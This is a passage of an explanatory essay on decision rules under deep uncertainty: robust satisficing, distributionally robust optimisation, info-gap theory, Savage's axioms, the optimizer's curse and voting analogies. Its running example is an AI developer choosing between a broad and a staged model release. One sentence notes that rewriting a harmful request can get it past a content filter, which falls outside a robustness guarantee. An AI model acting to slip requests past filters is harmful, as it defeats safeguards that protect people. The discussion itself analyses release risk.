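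The established alternative is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), in which the user fixes a radius instead of a target, considers every distribution within that radius of the data, and chooses the decision with the smallest worst-case expected loss. This is in effect maximin over distributions. If the radius is too small, the true distribution may lie outside it, and if it is too large, the decision guards against cases that will not occur. The practical argument for using a target is that people who run a business can usually name an acceptable cost more easily than a distance between probability distributions.

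In the release example, minimising fragility leads to a different choice from Ben-Haim's rule. Suppose that a common factor multiplies both estimated chances, and measure distance by how far the factor is from 1. Each increase of 1 in the factor lowers expected value by 20 under the broad release and by 4 under the staged one. Fragility is the worst ratio of shortfall to distance over all distributions, including very distant ones, so for any floor that both options meet on the estimates, it is about 20 for the broad release and about 4 for the staged one. Someone minimising fragility therefore chooses the staged release at a floor of 55. Ben-Haim's rule selects the broad release, because it stays above 55 until the factor reaches 2.25, while the staged release drops below 55 at 1.25. If the factor turns out to be 5, the broad release misses the floor by 55 and the staged release by 15. Ben-Haim's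 rule favours the option that can tolerate the larger error before missing the floor, while minimising fragility limits how fast the shortfall grows as the error increases. If the factor has a log-standard deviation of 1, the staged release is also less likely to meet this floor, at about 59% against 79%.

### What the guarantees cover

The constraint guarantees that if the true distribution is at distance *ε* from the data, the expected loss is at most *τ* + *kε*. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, Li, Xu and Zhan (2024) combined this guarantee with known results on how closely a sample resembles its population. They showed that, with a chosen level of confidence, the expected loss in the population is at most the target *τ* plus *k* times a margin that shrinks as the sample grows. If the decision is then applied to a different population, the bound rises by *k* times the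 distance between the two populations.

Their proof assumes that extreme values of the uncertain quantity are very rare and that the loss never changes faster than some fixed rate *L* as that quantity changes. Under these assumptions, fragility cannot exceed *L*. Their margin shrinks slowly with more data when many quantities are uncertain. With ten uncertain quantities, halving it takes about a thousand times as much data.

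The same three authors and a colleague published sharper results in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026). If the range of possible values is bounded, the sampling error in their bounds halves with four times the data, however many uncertain quantities there are. They also separated the drawback of robustness from its benefit. If the user chooses the decision that does best on the data, the loss can grow at rate *L* with the shift. Robust satisficing reduces the rate to *k*, but adds the extra loss the user has agreed to tolerate on the data. DRO keeps the rate at *L* but applies it only to the part of the shift beyond its radius, and adds a penalty that grows with the radius.

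An example from their paper shows the trade-off. A decision maker chooses *x* between 0 and 1, and the loss is the gap between 1 and *xz*. In the data, *z* is always 1, so the best choice on the data is *x* = 1, and DRO gives the same answer for any radius below 1. A robust satisficer willing to lose 0.1 on the data chooses *x* = 0.9. She loses 0.1 instead of 0 if *z* stays at 1, but 1.7 instead of 2 if *z* turns out to be 3.

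In their comparison, DRO does better when people know how large a shift to expect but not its direction. Robust satisficing can do better when they know the direction but have badly underestimated the size. They tested this on a company deciding how much stock to place in a network of sites before demand rises. When early orders were cheap and demand rose much more than planned, robust satisficing led to lower total costs than DRO. The advantage shrank as early orders became more expensive, and DRO did better when the company had overestimated the rise. An AI developer who expects misuse to exceed its laboratory estimates, but cannot say by how much, is closer to the case where robust satisficing can do better.

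### Is the new model better than the old one?

*Robust Satisficing* reports numerical studies of a share portfolio and an inventory network in which the robust satisficing model's decisions did better than DRO's on data not used to choose them. The paper attributes this partly to the optimiser's curse, in which the option with the best estimate tends to be one whose estimate is too optimistic. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021), which extends the model to a wider class of problems, reports similar advantages in prediction tasks when users tune each method's setting on held-out data.

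In *On the Equivalence and Performance of Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Satisficing*, Wang, Ran and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of convex problems using the Wasserstein distance, the two methods share the same family of solutions. For each robust satisficing target, there is a radius for distributionally robust optimization (DRO) that gives the same decision. In such problems, any advantage has to come from how people choose the target or radius. In a simulated prediction task, Li, Xu and Zhan found that the two methods had similar errors at their best settings. When the setting was within 15% of its best value, DRO's error could still rise to 0.30, while that of robust satisficing stayed around 0.125. A target may therefore be easier to get roughly right than a radius, at least in the simple linear task they simulated.

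### Recent extensions

Much of the recent work applies the idea to predictions. *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing* (Sim, Tang and colleagues, 2025) extended it to decisions based on a prediction model that may be wrong. The Long, Sim and Zhou model limits the expected loss, whereas the model in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) limits how far the actual outcome overshoots the target, in proportion to how far events depart from the prediction. This matters for one-off decisions, because a good expected value doesn't help once an incident has happened.

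Machine-learning researchers also use fragility in training. The method in *Iterative Robust Satisficing* trains a neural network to reach a target performance on its training distribution while keeping fragility as low as possible. In tests on images in which some categories are rare, data with misleading correlations, and numerical prediction, it improved performance on minority and worst-off groups without reducing overall accuracy. Each training step took about as much computation as usual.

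Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, apply the idea to combining several trained models into one. They ask how much worse the combined model could get if the mix of categories changed, for instance if toxic comments became more common. On four language datasets, it beat the robust training methods they compared it with, by the widest margin under severe shifts. With their distance measure, fragility grows without limit as the target approaches the loss already achieved on the reference data, a pattern like the one Ben-Haim found. This is because the measure assigns very small distances to small shifts near the reference. Under the Wasserstein distance, fragility stays below *L*.

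Their guarantee covers only changes in the mix of categories. They assume that new examples within each category look like the old ones. Someone who rewrites a harmful request to get past a filter changes the examples themselves, so a low fragility score would not protect against that.

### What an AI release may not satisfy

The Long, Sim and Zhou model uses the same set of possible distributions for every decision. But a release decision changes the distribution. Broad access brings in different users than staged access does, and people who want to misuse a model adapt to whatever limits they find. The developer would need a separate reference distribution for each release option and would have to decide how a given distance from one compares with the same distance from another. The developer faces the same difficulty in Ben-Haim's method when choosing how fast each option's errors grow.

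The bounds also depend on the largest possible loss, *M*. One term in those of Li, Mao and colleagues is 2*M*√(ln(2/δ)/(2*n*)), where *n* is the number of independent observations and δ the accepted chance that the bound fails. If *M* is 2,000, the loss from the incident in the example, and δ is 5%, this term alone is about 172 after 1,000 comparable releases, which is more than the whole benefit of a broad release. Reducing it to 10 would take about 295,000 releases. The bound may be loose, but no developer has close to 1,000 comparable releases to learn from.

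A developer could avoid sampling bounds by using the guarantee *τ* + *kε* on its own. This gives the rate at which results could worsen as *ε*, the distance between the test data and the world after release, increases. Turning that rate into a limit requires some idea of how large *ε* is. Li, Mao and colleagues note that reliable learning is generally impossible when the data could shift in any way. Some knowledge of the shift's size or direction has to come from outside the data.

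Ben-Haim suggests that coherent error sets can be found by trial and error, without knowing the distribution. On his account, animals, firms and investors whose error sets happen to be coherent survive more often, so coherent sets spread even if nobody understands why. This is plausible for an animal that forages every day, but severe AI incidents are meant to be so rare that a developer could use badly matched error sets for years without finding out. Developers could learn more from ordinary misuse, because they see many cases after each release. They can compare how far their forecasts missed under broad and under staged access, and so estimate the ratio of spreads that decided the ranking in the lognormal example. But they would have to assume that the same ratio holds for severe incidents, because cases of ordinary misuse cannot test that.

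## Can expected value cope with deep uncertainty?

Maximising expected value requires a probability for every outcome that matters, even when there is no past record to base it on. Defenders of the rule answer that people can use judgement to estimate these probabilities, and that those who refuse to do so make inconsistent choices.

### Savage's axioms

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known argument of this kind in 1954. He considered a person who ranks acts, where an act specifies an outcome for each state of the world. He proved that if her rankings obey certain axioms, she behaves as if she had a probability for every state and chose the act with the highest expected utility. Her rankings determine these probabilities, and they determine her utilities except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as on a temperature scale.

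The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* lists Savage's axioms. The ordering axiom requires that the developer can compare any two acts and that her preferences are never circular. The sure-thing principle requires her to ignore any state in which two acts have the same outcome when choosing between them. For example, if a broad and a staged release would turn out equally well if a rival released a similar model first, she should consider only the case in which no rival does. Savage also assumed that an outcome is as desirable in one state as in another, that the size of a prize does not affect which event she would rather bet on, and that she prefers some outcomes to others. The proof also needs some more technical conditions.

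Comparing bets gives a way to find a developer's probability without any data. She chooses between winning a prize if the release causes a severe incident and winning the same prize if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, and the number of red balls is varied. If she has no preference when two balls are red, her probability of an incident is 2%. The essay *On expected utility, part 4* uses such comparisons to argue that someone who accepts ordinary probabilities for urns should also accept them for questions about people on Mars.

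The axioms make her choices consistent, but they do not make 2% a good estimate. A developer who puts the chance at one in a million and another who puts it at one in three can both satisfy all the axioms. The ordering axiom is also a strong requirement under deep uncertainty, because she may be unable to choose between the two bets for any number of red balls from one to twenty. Savage intended the theory for "small worlds", in which a person can think through every relevant possibility in advance. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, argue that without information any choice of probabilities is arbitrary, and that admitting this can be more rational than pretending otherwise.

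### What inconsistency costs

People who break the axioms can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose them money. Suppose a company sells one ticket for 3 that pays 100 if an incident happens, and another for 95 that pays 100 if no incident happens. A customer who buys both pays 98 and collects 100 either way, so the company loses 2. This happens because the company's prices imply probabilities that add up to 98% instead of 100%. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

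Someone who declines to give a single probability can avoid this trap by refusing bets, but then she may miss a guaranteed gain. Suppose she thinks the chance of an incident lies between 10% and 80%, and accepts a bet only if its expected value is at least zero across that range. One bet pays 15 if the incident happens and loses 10 if it does not. Its expected value is −7.5 at 10%, so she refuses it. The opposite bet pays 15 if there is no incident and loses 10 if there is one. Its expected value is −5 at 80%, so she refuses that too. Accepting both would have earned her 5 whether or not an incident happened. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, uses a pair of bets like this to argue that rational people have precise probabilities.

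She would accept the pair if she judged both bets together, because the uncertainty cancels out. So the example is a stronger objection to applying a floor to each decision separately than to having a floor at all. The problem still matters in practice, because a company that sets a floor for every project can reject two projects whose risks offset each other.

### The complete class theorems

Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions led to an argument for expected value that starts from outcomes instead of preferences. Suppose a decision maker works out how well each option does in every possible state of the world. An option is inadmissible if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. If there are finitely many states and the decision maker can choose between options by lottery, then by the complete class theorems every admissible option maximises expected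 value for some prior, meaning some assignment of probabilities to the states before further evidence arrives.

In the geometric proof, each option is a point with one coordinate for its value in each state. Lotteries over the options fill in the space between the points, forming a shape with no dents. An admissible option lies on the shape's outer edge, where a flat surface can touch the shape without cutting through it. The tilt of that surface gives each state a weight, and the weights, scaled to add up to 1, are the prior. With infinitely many states, the result needs further conditions.

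Suppose the release example has only two states. In the first, the estimated chances of an incident are right, and the broad release is worth 80 and the staged release 56. In the second, the true chances are eight times the estimates, and the broad release is worth −60 and the staged release 28. The staged release has the higher expected value if the second state's probability is above about 21%. A robust satisficer who picks the staged release at a floor of 0 therefore acts as if she gave the second state a probability above that threshold.

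If her floor were 60, she would pick the broad release, as if she thought the second state was less than 21% likely. Only her requirement has changed, while her evidence about incidents is the same. The theorem guarantees that some prior fits each sensible choice, but it doesn't show that she should have started from a prior, or which prior she should have used.

### Broome's advice

In *A Small Chance of Disaster* (Broome, 2013), John Broome writes that the only sound justification he knows for expected utility theory is to defend its axioms one by one, and that there are genuine reasons to doubt them. He still thinks the theory is nearer to the truth than its rivals. He advises doing one's best with the probabilities, which includes taking unlikely outcomes into account. A fire extinguisher can be worth buying even though the house will probably never burn. He criticises climate reports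 for concentrating on what is likely to happen, when an unlikely disaster may matter more to the decision.

A developer who follows Broome's advice would include in her average the cases in which the true chance is 5% or 20%. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Climate Science* calls Broome's approach bold and asks how a decision maker who is torn could settle on precise figures without being arbitrary. The developer can deliberate further or combine the views of people who disagree, but either way she ends up with a single probability distribution.

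Heal and Millner (2015) object that expected utility requires a decision maker to merge the probabilities from rival models into a single distribution, even when she has little confidence in her ability to tell which model is best. A 1% chance based on a thousand past cases then counts the same as a 1% chance that averages several guesses.

### Ellsberg's urns

Most people's preference for the known mixture in Ellsberg's urns suggests that they treat those two kinds of 1% differently. In the version in Ben-Haim's lecture notes, the known urn holds 49 white and 51 black balls, and most people choose it whether black or white wins the prize.

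No single probability can explain choosing the known urn both when black wins and when white wins. Someone who prefers the known urn when black wins must think the unknown urn gives less than a 51% chance of black, and so more than a 49% chance of white. She should then prefer the unknown urn when white wins.

Ben-Haim explains the choices by letting errors about the unknown urn grow faster than errors about the known one. Suppose they grow twice as fast, and a person's best estimate for white in the unknown urn is 50%. At horizon *h*, the worst chance of white is 49% × (1 − *h*) in the known urn and 50% × (1 − 2*h*) in the unknown one. The two are equal at a horizon of about 0.02, where both are about 48%. If she would be satisfied with a 45% chance, the known urn's robustness, the largest horizon at which it still meets that requirement, is about 0.08, and the unknown urn's is 0.05. For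 black, the known urn has a better estimate and its errors grow more slowly. She therefore chooses the known urn both times, as most people do. She would switch to the unknown urn for white only if she insisted on a chance above about 48%.

The info-gap account fits the choices, though whoever applies it can choose how fast the errors grow. It also shows that info-gap reasoning can violate Savage's axioms. Whether that counts against the axioms depends on whether the people who choose this way are making a mistake. Broome attributes people's frequent violations of expected utility theory to the difficulty of applying it. But the urn problem takes little arithmetic, and a person can fully understand the contradiction and still prefer to know the mixture.

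### The optimizer's curse

A different objection applies even when every estimate is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than its estimate. Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and an analyst estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, although the chosen option is worth 0. Each estimate is right on average, but choosing the highest one favours options that were overestimated.

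The curse weakens when the options differ in true value, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their correction (2007) fixed an error in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the corrected average disappointment is 0.54, up from 0.22 in the original paper, and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time.

Their remedy is Bayesian. The analyst gives the true values a prior, combines it with each estimate, and ranks the options by the result. In the simplest case, true values of comparable options follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *t*, and an estimate *V* has a normal error with standard deviation *s*. The corrected value is

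$$E(v\mid V)=m+\frac{t^2}{t^2+s^2}\,(V-m)$$

The correction pulls every estimate towards the mean, and pulls unreliable ones further. Suppose the developer estimates the broad release at 80 and the staged release at 56, with error standard deviations of 40 and 10. If comparable releases are worth 40 on average, with a standard deviation of 20, the corrected values are 48 for the broad release and 52.8 for the staged one, so the staged release has the higher value. If the average is 60 instead, the corrected values are 64 and 56.8, so the broad release has the higher value. The ranking changes at an average of 48.

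If the prior is right, Smith and Winkler's correction removes the optimizer's curse. But in a lecture on *The Optimizer's Curse*, Ben-Haim (2024) asks, "where do you get these pdf's?", meaning the probability distributions. Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as Gelman (2026) notes in *The optimizer's curse*. This method partly answers Ben-Haim's question, since it can estimate the prior from a group of similar options. A charity comparing hundreds of programmes can learn a lot this way, but a developer with two ways of releasing a new kind of model can learn very little.

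Ben-Haim instead ranks the options by robustness, which here is (*V* − *r*)/*s*, the number of error units by which the estimate exceeds the floor *r*. At a floor of 40, the broad release scores 1 and the staged release 1.6. The ranking switches at a floor of 48, which matches the earlier figure only because of the numbers chosen. The two methods are still similar, because both discount an estimate according to its unreliability and its distance from a reference point. That point is the value of comparable options in the Bayesian correction and the value the decision maker needs in Ben-Haim's method.

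Replacing the prior with a floor doesn't remove the optimizer's curse. If the three worthless options have equally reliable estimates, the most robust one is the one with the highest estimate, and that estimate still exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) showed that overvaluation occurs whenever someone chooses an uncertain option because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. A robust satisficer is better protected only in that she plans on getting the floor rather than the estimate, and her margin above the floor is probably smaller than she thinks.

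### What a wide prior does to the release decision

The conflict in the running example may arise only because the 1% and 0.2% chances are treated as known exactly. A defender of expected value can reply that averaging over a wide range of possible probabilities would also favour the staged release.

Suppose again that the ratio of the true chance to the estimate is lognormal with a median of 1. The average ratio is then $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, where *σ* is the log-standard deviation. It rises from 1 when *σ* is 0 to about 1.65 when *σ* is 1 and 7.4 when *σ* is 2. At *σ* = 2, the ratio has about a 1% probability of exceeding 100, which would put the chance of an incident under a broad release above 100%. The calculation therefore caps every chance at 100%.

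| Log-standard deviation | Expected value of broad release | Expected value of staged release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 56 |
| 1 | 67 | 53 |
| 2 | −13 | 33 |

Expected value falls because underestimating the chance by some factor is a larger error, in percentage points, than overestimating it by the same factor. If the estimate is 1%, a true chance of 10% is 9 points higher, while a true chance of 0.1% is only 0.9 points lower. *Scientific uncertainty and climate change* (Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues, 2014) similarly argues that if each degree of warming does more damage than the last, greater uncertainty about the temperature always increases expected damage.

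The two releases have equal expected values when *σ* is about 1.36, meaning that about two thirds of the time the developer expects to be right to within a factor of about four. If *σ* is larger, maximizing expected value also leads to the staged release. So the reply works for this example, and anyone who is deeply unsure about the chance of an incident should stop quoting 80 for the broad release.

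But the result depends on the least certain part of the prior. At *σ* = 2, there is a one-in-eight probability that the true chance is more than ten times the estimate, and those cases produce about three quarters of the broad release's expected loss from incidents. If the developer keeps the same prior up to eight times the estimate and moves all the remaining probability to that point, the broad release is worth 51 and the staged release 50, which reverses the ranking. Removing the cap at 1 would lower the broad release's value from −13 to −48, because of how the calculation treats the most extreme 1% of cases.

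Evidence does little to settle what that part of the prior should look like. With *σ* = 1 again, we can add a small probability that the developer has misunderstood the danger and both true chances are fifty times the estimates. If that probability is 1%, the broad release is worth 57 and the staged release 51. If it is 3%, the broad release is worth 38 and the staged release 48. Suppose she has made twenty forecasts of similar risks and never been wrong by that much. Even if such errors occur in 3% of forecasts, she would have more than an even chance of such a record. She therefore cannot tell from twenty forecasts whether the figure is 1% or 3%, and which release is better depends on it. Broome himself makes the general point that we learn more from data about the centre of a distribution than about its edges.

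The economist Martin Weitzman argued that a small probability of catastrophe could dominate decisions about climate change. Broome replies that the badness of a catastrophe must have some limit, because we are "a finite species living on a finite planet". He adds that a one-in-a-hundred chance of billions of deaths is about as bad, in expectation, as the tens of millions of deaths that ordinary climate change is likely to cause. A limit therefore keeps the expected value finite, but an unlikely catastrophe can still determine which option ranks highest. In the release example, the loss cannot exceed 2,000, yet a difference of a couple of percentage points in probability still changes the ranking.

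The width of the prior matters here only because the developer took 1% as the median. If she takes it as the mean, the expected values stay at 80 and 56 however wide the prior is, since each depends only on the average chance. Few people who write down "about 1%" know whether they meant the median or the mean. When a wide prior favours the staged release, it can also create a new disagreement between expected value and robust satisficing. At *σ* = 2, expected value selects the staged release, but a robust satisficer who needs 60 selects the broad one, because on the best estimates the staged release falls short of 60.

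### Meeting a floor as a kind of expected utility

That disagreement seems to show that caring about a floor is incompatible with expected utility. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, showed that it isn't. They started from a utility function that never falls as outcomes improve and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. A function like that has the same form as the cumulative probability of a random quantity. So the utility of an outcome *x* can be read as the probability that *x* is at least as good as some uncertain target *T*. If the target is independent of the options, the expected utility of an option is its probability of meeting the target:

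$$U(x)=P(T\le x),\qquad EU(a)=P(X_a\ge T)$$

where *X_a* is the uncertain outcome of option *a*. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, proved the matching result for Savage's theory. Nobody could tell from a person's choices whether she was maximising expected utility or the chance of meeting an uncertain target.

When the target is a known floor, the utility function is a step that assigns 0 to every outcome below the floor and 1 to every outcome at or above it. Maximising the probability of meeting the floor is therefore the same as maximising expected utility with this function, and it obeys Savage's axioms. When the proxy property holds, a robust satisficer makes the same choices as this expected utility maximiser. The remaining question is whether she needs to state any probabilities to make those choices.

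An uncertain floor replaces the single step in utility with several smaller ones. Suppose the developer thinks her floor is equally likely to be 40 or 56, and the log-standard deviation is 1 for both releases. The broad release has an 86.4% chance of meeting the lower floor and a 78.5% chance of meeting the higher one, an average of about 82%. The staged release has chances of 94.6% and 50%, an average of about 72%. She should choose the broad release, although the staged one would be better if she knew the floor was 40. Bordley and LiCalzi also use targets to explain risk aversion, since someone who thinks low targets are most likely has a utility function that rises steeply at first and then flattens.

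The independence condition can fail. If a rival's release would cut the developer's revenue and also raise the revenue she needs to survive, her outcome and her floor both depend on that release. Bordley and LiCalzi suggest setting a separate target for each state and weighting the results by the states' probabilities. *Benchmarking real-valued acts* (Castagnoli and LiCalzi, 2006) treats expected utility as the special case in which the target is independent of the options.

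The step function ignores how bad a failure is, which is a defect for decisions about dangerous technology. With a floor of 0 on the final outcome, a loss of 1 and a loss of 1,900 both score 0, so a developer sure to miss the floor would have no reason to limit the damage. Savage's axioms allow such preferences because they hardly restrict the shape of the utility function. A regulator who cares about the size of a failure would need a utility function that keeps falling as outcomes get further below the floor, and would then have to estimate how likely the worst failures are.

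## Is robust satisficing a rational rule?

Economists can describe someone who insists on a minimum acceptable outcome as maximising an unusual utility function, but that does not show that anyone ought to choose this way. Mogensen and Thorstad examined whether robust satisficing is a good rule in its own right. They considered RAND's version rather than info-gap theory. RAND's version counts the cases in which an option does acceptably, where a case is either a possible future or a probability distribution consistent with the evidence.

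### One distribution among many

Broome advises using one's best guesses. One objection is that the best option on one probability distribution may be a disaster on most of the others. Mogensen and Thorstad argue that this objection also counts against the usual rules for imprecise probabilities, even though those rules start from the whole set of distributions.

Suppose the developer in the running example thinks the true chance of an incident could be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 times her estimate. Each factor gives each release a different expected value. She can also hold the model back, which is worth 0 whatever the factor. The broad release has the highest expected value at factors of 1 and 2, the staged release at 4 and 8, and holding back at 16 and 32.

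| Rule | What it permits | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Any option that is best on at least one distribution | All three options |
| Maximal | Any option, unless another is better on every distribution | All three options |
| Conservative | Only an option that is best on every distribution | No option |
| Maxmin expected utility | The option whose lowest expected value is highest | Holding back |
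| Hurwicz | The option with the highest weighted average of its lowest and highest expected values | Broad if the lowest value gets less than about 5% of the weight, staged up to about 45%, holding back above that |

If the developer considered every whole-number factor from 1 to 32, the broad release would be best at only two of them, and the Liberal rule would still permit it. Maxmin expected utility is too restrictive, because the factor of 32 alone rules out both releases. The Hurwicz rule uses two distributions and ignores everything between them. Mogensen and Thorstad imagine two tax policies that do equally well if markets work as the textbooks describe and equally badly if markets fail severely, but one does better under moderate failure. The Hurwicz rule ranks them equally, and would favor the weaker one if it did slightly better at either extreme.

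In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2024) discusses a repair for the Liberal rule (which he calls E-admissibility). The decision maker first removes every option that is not best on any distribution, then applies maxmin expected utility to the rest. She therefore weighs benefits against risks before applying the cautious rule. In the release example, however, all three options survive the first step, and maxmin then favours holding back because of the factor of 32. The repair addresses the complaint that the Liberal rule permits too much, but one extreme distribution can still determine the choice.

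### What counts as "more"

The complaint against all these rules is that one or two distributions can outweigh many others. Saying that more distributions count against an option than for it requires measuring the size of each group, and such a measure looks very much like a probability.

The earlier count of futures at a floor of 0 shows the problem. Replacing the six doubling factors with the whole numbers from 1 to 32 cut the broad release's pass rate from 3 in 6 to 5 in 32 and the staged release's from 4 in 6 to 15 in 32, although neither the releases nor the evidence had changed. The longer list gives far more weight to large errors, because half of its factors are above 16, compared with one of the six doublings. On either list, the pass rate is the probability of meeting the floor for someone who thinks every factor on the list is equally likely.

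The staged release leads on both lists because larger factors are worse for both releases. When options respond differently to the same error, the choice of list can reverse the ranking. Suppose that spending a year on defences before any release would meet the floor only if the factor is 8 or more. This option passes in three of the six cases on the list of doublings, compared with four for the staged release, but in 25 of the 32 cases on the list of whole numbers, compared with 15 for the staged release.

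If the weights are probabilities, the developer does not need a special rule. Savage pointed out that someone who gives a probability to each of several probability distributions can average them into one, so once she accepts a set of weights, she can maximise expected value. The six doublings average 10.5, at which the broad release is worth −110 and the staged release 18, so expected value favours the staged release. The whole numbers average 16.5, at which the broad release is worth −230 and the staged release −6, so it favours holding back.

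Starr's domain criterion, which chooses the option that is best under the most probability assignments, has the same difficulty. Starr wanted to improve on the Laplace criterion, which treats every state of the world as equally probable. He thought a choice should not depend on a single probability assignment, so he gave every possible assignment equal weight. But if those weights are treated as probabilities, averaging over the assignments makes every state equally probable again.

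Mogensen and Thorstad reply on behalf of robust satisficing that a probability measure applies to a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. On the view of the philosopher James Joyce and others, even an ideal reasoner should have an imprecise opinion when the evidence is thin, and a whole set of distributions represents that opinion. No member of the set is the correct one, so a measure of how much of the set makes an option acceptable is not the probability of anything.

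In a talk on his paper with Thorstad, Mogensen said that they were "not totally sure how persuasive this rejoinder is". People may find the measure appealing only because they are implicitly treating it as a probability. Researchers on deep uncertainty also often describe probabilities as unknown, which suggests that a correct distribution exists.

The reply is much weaker when the analyst counts futures, as most RDM studies do, because exactly one future will happen. Whether the developer can use it depends on what she means by an error factor. If she thinks there is a true rate at which releases like hers lead to incidents, one of the factors is right, and her weights are probabilities. If she thinks that no single figure would be justified even after perfect reasoning, she can use the reply. But she must still choose between the doublings and the whole numbers, and denying that the weights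 are probabilities does not help her do so.

### Why good enough?

Wanting an option that does well across many probability distributions is no reason to settle for "good enough" on each of them. Starr's criterion, for example, ranks options by how many distributions each one is best on, so it favors robust options without satisficing.

Simon's reason for satisficing does not apply to an RDM team's final choice. His satisficer examines options one at a time and stops at the first that meets her standard, which saves her the effort of looking further. An RDM team does search for new options during a study, but at the end it compares the candidates side by side, when the analysis is already done. The philosopher Michael Slote defended satisficing even in that situation, but his claim is much harder to accept than Simon's. He argued in 1984 that a person may rationally accept a good price for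 her house even if she knows she could get more with no extra effort.

A robust satisficer maximises the share of cases in which she gets an acceptable result. *The satisficing vs optimizing debate*, a web essay critical of info-gap theory, argues that any satisficing problem can be restated as an optimisation problem, so the useful question is which quantities a method optimises and which it only keeps above a minimum. For robust satisficing, the question is why anyone should maximise the share of cases with an acceptable result instead of the share with the best result.

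Mogensen and Thorstad look for an answer in the theory of voting. Philosophers sometimes picture a set of distributions as a committee, with each distribution casting a vote. Let *R* be the set of distributions, *r* the floor, and *EV_P(o)* the expected value of option *o* on distribution *P*. Two parts of *R* matter for each option:

$$M_o=\{P\in R:\ EV_P(o)\ge EV_P(o')\ \text{for every option } o'\},\qquad S_o=\{P\in R:\ EV_P(o)\ge r\}$$

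Starr's criterion chooses the option with the largest *M_o*. This is plurality voting, in which each voter names one favourite. Robust satisficing chooses the option with the largest *S_o*, which is approval voting, in which each voter names every acceptable candidate. Some applied researchers now use Starr's label for the approval version. For example, *Decision support for sustainable forest harvest planning using multi-scenario multiobjective robust optimization* (2024) defines the "domain criterion" as the share of scenarios in which a harvest plan meets a minimum set by the user.

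Plurality voting has the well-known defect that splitting one option into two similar ones can change the winner. In Mogensen and Thorstad's example, 60% of voters prefer a carbon tax combined with a subsidy and 40% prefer the tax alone, so the combination wins. If the ballot instead lists two combinations with slightly different subsidies, the 60% may divide equally between them, and the tax alone wins with 40%.

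The same thing can happen to the AI developer. Suppose she considers error factors from 1 to 5. The broad release is best at 1 and 2, and the staged release at 3, 4 and 5. Now suppose she lists three versions of the staged release that differ only in how quickly the limits come off, and each is best at a different one of those three factors. The broad release then wins under Starr's criterion, because it is best at two factors and each staged version is best at only one. With a floor of 40, the original staged release is acceptable at all five factors and the broad release at three, and listing extra versions does not change either count.

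Mogensen and Thorstad think that vote-splitting is a worse problem for decisions than for elections, because distributions, unlike real voters, cannot agree to support one candidate. An analyst can also divide any policy into as many versions as she likes, so if a rule suffers from vote-splitting, its recommendation can depend on how she lists the options.

Helgeson's account of the Boston reservoirs suggests a more practical reason for a floor. Once the analysts know in which climates the reservoirs would miss the floor, scientists only need to judge how plausible those climates are, which they can do more credibly than they can forecast the climate in detail. The drawback, as Helgeson points out, is that the passing and failing climates each include very different outcomes, which makes it harder to say how good or bad either group is. If the floor for the broad release were 0, the developer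 would only have to judge whether the chance of an incident is above 5%.

### A fixed floor or a limit on regret

Approval voting avoids the problem only if the voters' standard does not depend on which other candidates are running. Amartya Sen's condition α states this requirement precisely: an option that wins from a list must still win after other options are removed. Robust satisficing meets the condition with a fixed floor but not with RAND's usual limit on regret, because regret depends on the best option available.

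The developer's five factors show how this goes wrong. The staged release stays within a regret limit of 20 at four factors, and the broad release does so at three. She then considers another option, selling tools that protect against misuse, which would be worth 10 at factors 1 to 3 and 70 at factors 4 and 5.

| Option | Regret of at most 20, releases only | Regret of at most 20, with the tools | Value of at least 40, with or without the tools |
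|---|---|---|---|
| Broad release | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Staged release | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Protective tools | not offered | 2 | 2 |

Under the regret limit, adding the tools as an option makes the broad release rank first, even though the tools do not. Under the fixed floor, the staged release ranks first with or without the tools.

According to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), this feature of regret is very widespread, and people have recognised it since Savage's 1951 paper on regret. Some economists defend it. Jörg Stoye proposed weaker conditions that the minimax regret rule, which minimises the largest regret, does satisfy. One is that a new option cannot change the choice among the old ones if, in every scenario, some old option is at least as good as the new one. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) builds a regret rule on a similar condition.

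A regret limit also satisfies this weaker condition, since adding such an option leaves every regret unchanged. The protective tools do affect the result, because they are the best option at factors 4 and 5. Vote-splitting is less of a problem for a regret limit than for Starr's criterion, because nearly identical versions of a policy hardly change the best result available and therefore hardly change any option's regret. The remaining disagreement is whether the staged release becomes a worse choice when the developer learns that something else would have done much better in a dangerous world. Lempert's team thinks it does, because decision makers want to avoid choices that will look foolish afterwards.

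Mogensen and Thorstad also argue for a fixed floor by appealing to catastrophes. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, yet every policy would have zero regret. But a fixed floor gives no guidance when every option misses it. At a factor of 16, the staged release loses 4 and the broad release loses 220, and a fixed floor of 0 does not distinguish between them.

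The choice of measure can matter in practice. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) ranks climate policies by their largest regret and by their average regret. The two measures give similar results until 2050, but after that they imply different dates for emissions to become net negative. The paper warns that satisficing measures might change the ranking more.

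### Other ways to count the votes

The voting argument shows that approval voting is better than plurality voting, but not that it is the best method. Mogensen and Thorstad regard this gap as the strongest obstacle to justifying robust satisficing, because other voting methods need no standard of acceptability.

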